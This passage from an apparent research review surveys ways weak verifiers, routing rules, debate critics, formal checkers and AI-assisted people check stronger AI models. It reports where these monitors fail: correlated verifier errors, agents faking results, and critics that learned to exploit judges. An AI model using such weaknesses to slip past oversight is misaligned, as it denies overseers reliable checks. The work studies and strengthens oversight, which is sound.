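| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| A right answer whenever there was one | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Picking the generator's most common answer fails whenever the generator makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer. Averaging the reward models' scores avoids this problem but weights poor verifiers as heavily as good ones, which matters here because the verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

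Weaver gives better verifiers more weight. Measuring how good each one is would normally take many labeled answers, but Weaver estimates it mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, separately among right answers and among wrong ones. If a share *p* of the answers is right, and two verifiers have acceptance rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ and miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the covariance of their verdicts is

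*c*₁₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*₁ − *m*₁)(*a*₂ − *m*₂)

Under this assumption, verifiers agree more often than chance only because they respond to whether the answer is right. Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to find how well each one separates right from wrong:

(*a*₁ − *m*₁)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / (*p*(1 − *p*)*c*₂₃)

For example, if half the answers are right and the covariances *c*₁₂, *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, so the first verifier's acceptance rate is 60 points above its miss rate. The root could also be −0.6, so the method has to assume that the verifiers are mostly better than guessing. The first verifier's overall share of acceptances then gives the two rates separately. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once and estimates *p* from a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions, sometimes as few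 as five questions.

Weaver combines the verdicts by multiplying the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*m* for each verifier that accepts it and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*) for each that rejects it, where *a* is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and *m* is the share of wrong ones. Suppose a good verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while three poor verifiers each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the good one accepts an answer and the poor ones reject it, a plain vote rejects the answer three to one, but Weaver multiplies the odds that it is right by 9 × 0.8³, or about 4.6.

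The method works less well when verifiers share errors. If several verifiers miss the same wrong answers, they agree more often, which raises the equations' estimates of their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attribute partly to correlated errors on hard questions. Kohli gained little from weighting the votes of nine judges, perhaps because those judges differed less in quality than Weaver's verifiers did. Weaver also works less well on very hard problems, such as those in the AIMO 2024 competition, where few of the generator's answers are right.

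Weaver's verifiers are weak in that they are unreliable, but the largest are about the same size as the generator. In a smaller version, verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters chose among answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for picking the most common answer. Neither result shows how well a group of small verifiers would check a much stronger model.

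### When to pay for a stronger check

When a strong verifier can check only some answers, the system needs a rule for choosing which ones. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best rule has two cutoffs. The system rejects answers that the weak verifier scores below the lower cutoff, accepts those above the upper cutoff, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

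The proof assumes that the weak score *w* is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and so on for every score. Let accepting a wrong answer cost as much as *A* strong checks, and rejecting a right one as much as *B*. Accepting an answer then costs *A*(1 − *w*) on average, rejecting it costs *Bw*, and checking it costs 1. The cheapest policy is to accept if *w* is above 1 − 1/*A*, reject if *w* is below 1/*B*, and check otherwise. With *A* = 20 and *B* = 5, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 0.2. (If mistakes are cheap enough for the cutoffs to cross, the strong check is never worth its price.)

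Even a perfectly calibrated verifier saves money only if many of its scores are near 0 or 1. If 80% of a generator's answers are right, a verifier that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but with these cutoffs every answer would go to the strong check.

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also built a version that adjusts its cutoffs as it works. Each time the strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper cutoff rises if the answer scored above it and falls if the answer scored below. For a target miss rate of 15%, the rise is proportional to 0.85 and the fall to 0.15, so the cutoff settles where 15% of wrong answers score above it. The system also has to send a few randomly chosen high-scoring answers to the strong check, because otherwise it could not detect the misses.

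On small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers checked every digit, using the strong verifier for every check solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The adaptive rule solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks, and using the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. The rule reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong verifier for every check reached 63.5% with 2.8.

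Kiyani and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays near its target whatever the verifier and the questions, but the guarantee is loose for small samples. With spot checks on 10% of the confident verdicts and typical settings (a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence), the formula allows the miss rate to exceed its target by about 35 percentage points for 1,000 wrong answers and about 3 points for 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates settled close to the target.

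If a weak verifier gives a strong generator's errors the same high scores as its correct answers, the rule can keep misses down only by sending nearly everything to the strong check. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so the system could meet it while missing every error of some rare kind. The rule treats the strong check as always right, which is a problem when the work comes from the most capable model available and no such check exists.

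### Criticism from a stronger model

A weak verifier may need only a hint about where to look. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges a written critique from a stronger model. That model was both the proposer, which wrote and defended an answer, and the critic, which could agree or disagree with it. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The models were not trained for these roles, unlike those in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

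The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone and how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, each of which combines precision and recall.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Critic solves | Judge solves | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
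| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that gained, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points because the baseline improved. On the code tasks, giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

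*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the experiment by the same three authors, describes the result as a "capabilities threshold" that the judge has to be above. The table doesn't show such a threshold in solving ability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of its tasks and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its tasks and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but a judge's solving rate is a poor guide to whether a critic will help.

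In the three pairings that gained, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, while in the other two it had no real advantage. The judges in those three pairings also checked the critic's claims. In transcripts of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that these judges did their own checking in 91% to 100% of cases with a critic present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the five pairings can't show whether a better critic or a judge that checks its claims would be enough by itself.

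One task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected requests only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the total is at least 5. In another task, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection after filling in a table of checks with a special case for zero that wasn't in the code.

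A single critique was enough. Removing all the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the pairings that gained.

The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so using the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A separate judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. Critics in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues did have that incentive, and they learned to exploit the judge unless their critiques were kept short.

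### Parts that a program can check

Sometimes a program can do the part of the check that a language-model judge does badly. Mei and Douglas's Lean verifier combines programs with language-model judges and rejects a statement if it fails any one check. The rates below are calculated from their published counts and use the original labels, some of which are wrong.

| Test set | Correct statements rejected, combined check | Correct statements rejected, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements accepted, combined check | Wrong statements accepted, GPT-5.5 alone |
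|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for special functions | 45% | 18% | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| Undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet) | 15% | 8% | 6.9% | 12.7% |
| Graduate mathematics (Beyond Compilation) | 38% | 11% | 2.8% | 9.4% |

Much of the reduction in misses comes from the combined check being stricter, and its balanced accuracy is no higher than GPT-5.5's on any of the three sets. The better reason to use the programs is that they catch errors the judges accept. On the graduate set, the numerical test flagged 41 statements labeled correct, and expert reviewers found a defect in every one.

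Another program checks for contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. The proof still compiled for a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts also increase, which is impossible. Every language-model judge accepted the statement and Lean accepted the proof, although the theorem established nothing about the actual zeros.

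These programs also miss errors. The numerical test can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points it didn't sample, and there are many statements it can't evaluate. A Lean statement that covers fewer cases than the original can pass every test, because it is true for those cases.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labor to agents' logs. A language model turns the user's request into rules and answers small questions about the log, ordinary code reads off prices and dates where it can, and a solver then tests the rules. Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the booking fails the check.

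When judging whether agents had faked their results, plain judges were right 78–85% of the time about 7-billion-parameter agents but only 62–71% of the time about 72-billion-parameter ones. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed above 90%, even when a 7-billion-parameter judge checked the largest agents. However, the labels came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores measure agreement with those models, and an error that most of them missed would count as correct work. This weakens the evidence that a weak verifier can keep up with a stronger generator.

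FormalJudge also scored about 15 to 22 points higher on the faked results than a judge that wrote and ran Python checks. More of this advantage probably comes from breaking the request into small questions than from the mathematical guarantees of formal proof, which Zhou, Sheng and colleagues credit. In the Paris example every price and date is known, so Python would compare them just as reliably.

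According to Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, most of the remaining errors came from turning the request into rules and extracting facts from the log. The solver can't correct either kind of error, because its proof covers only the rules and facts it receives. If the model overlooks the condition about the hotel, the solver passes the trip even if it violates that condition. The facts also have to come from a source the agent can't fake, unlike the consent field in Rhodes's study.

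### People with AI help

People are the most widely used stronger check, and they increasingly use AI to help them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, tested whether this works on 3,957 questions, including spotting deception, checking facts and recognizing unsafe plans by agents. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

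Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. One form of help showed people up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

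| | No help | Sonnet's candidates | No help | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that the helping model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better on questions the model had got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's candidates and 11.5 points with Gemini's subtasks. The highest accuracy possible from choosing between Sonnet's verdict and the human's fell from 78.0% to about 72%. People recognized the danger in detailed plans for unsafe actions 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

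People answered the questions themselves instead of marking the model's answers, so these figures aren't quite detection rates. Shi and colleagues also describe the comparison as observational, so differences between the conditions other than the help could explain part of the drop. But the way people used the help makes it plausible that the help caused some of it. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong and another listed candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right one. On a set of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left people little to work out for themselves.

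Shi and colleagues then tried to choose between the human and AI answers automatically, for example by using whichever was more confident. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and method, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources. These rules can work well only if the confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and here they did so only moderately.

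People's own research can also mislead them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on simple ways for people to check a model and found that none had an overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people seemed to check a model successfully. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If people know the answers to 20% of the questions a model gets wrong, this strategy adds 8 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 1 point if the model is right 95% of the time. The 20% should also fall as models learn more of what people know, a point the paper's 2025 preprint makes about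 people's knowledge advantage.

Expertise helps a verifier even when defects are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no obvious sign. They fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who rated themselves more proficient in Python supervised more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

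Shi and colleagues propose giving people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but no verdict. Online research misled people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, but those people already knew which answer they were checking, which may explain the different result. An experiment could test this by varying only whether people see the model's answer before or after the evidence.
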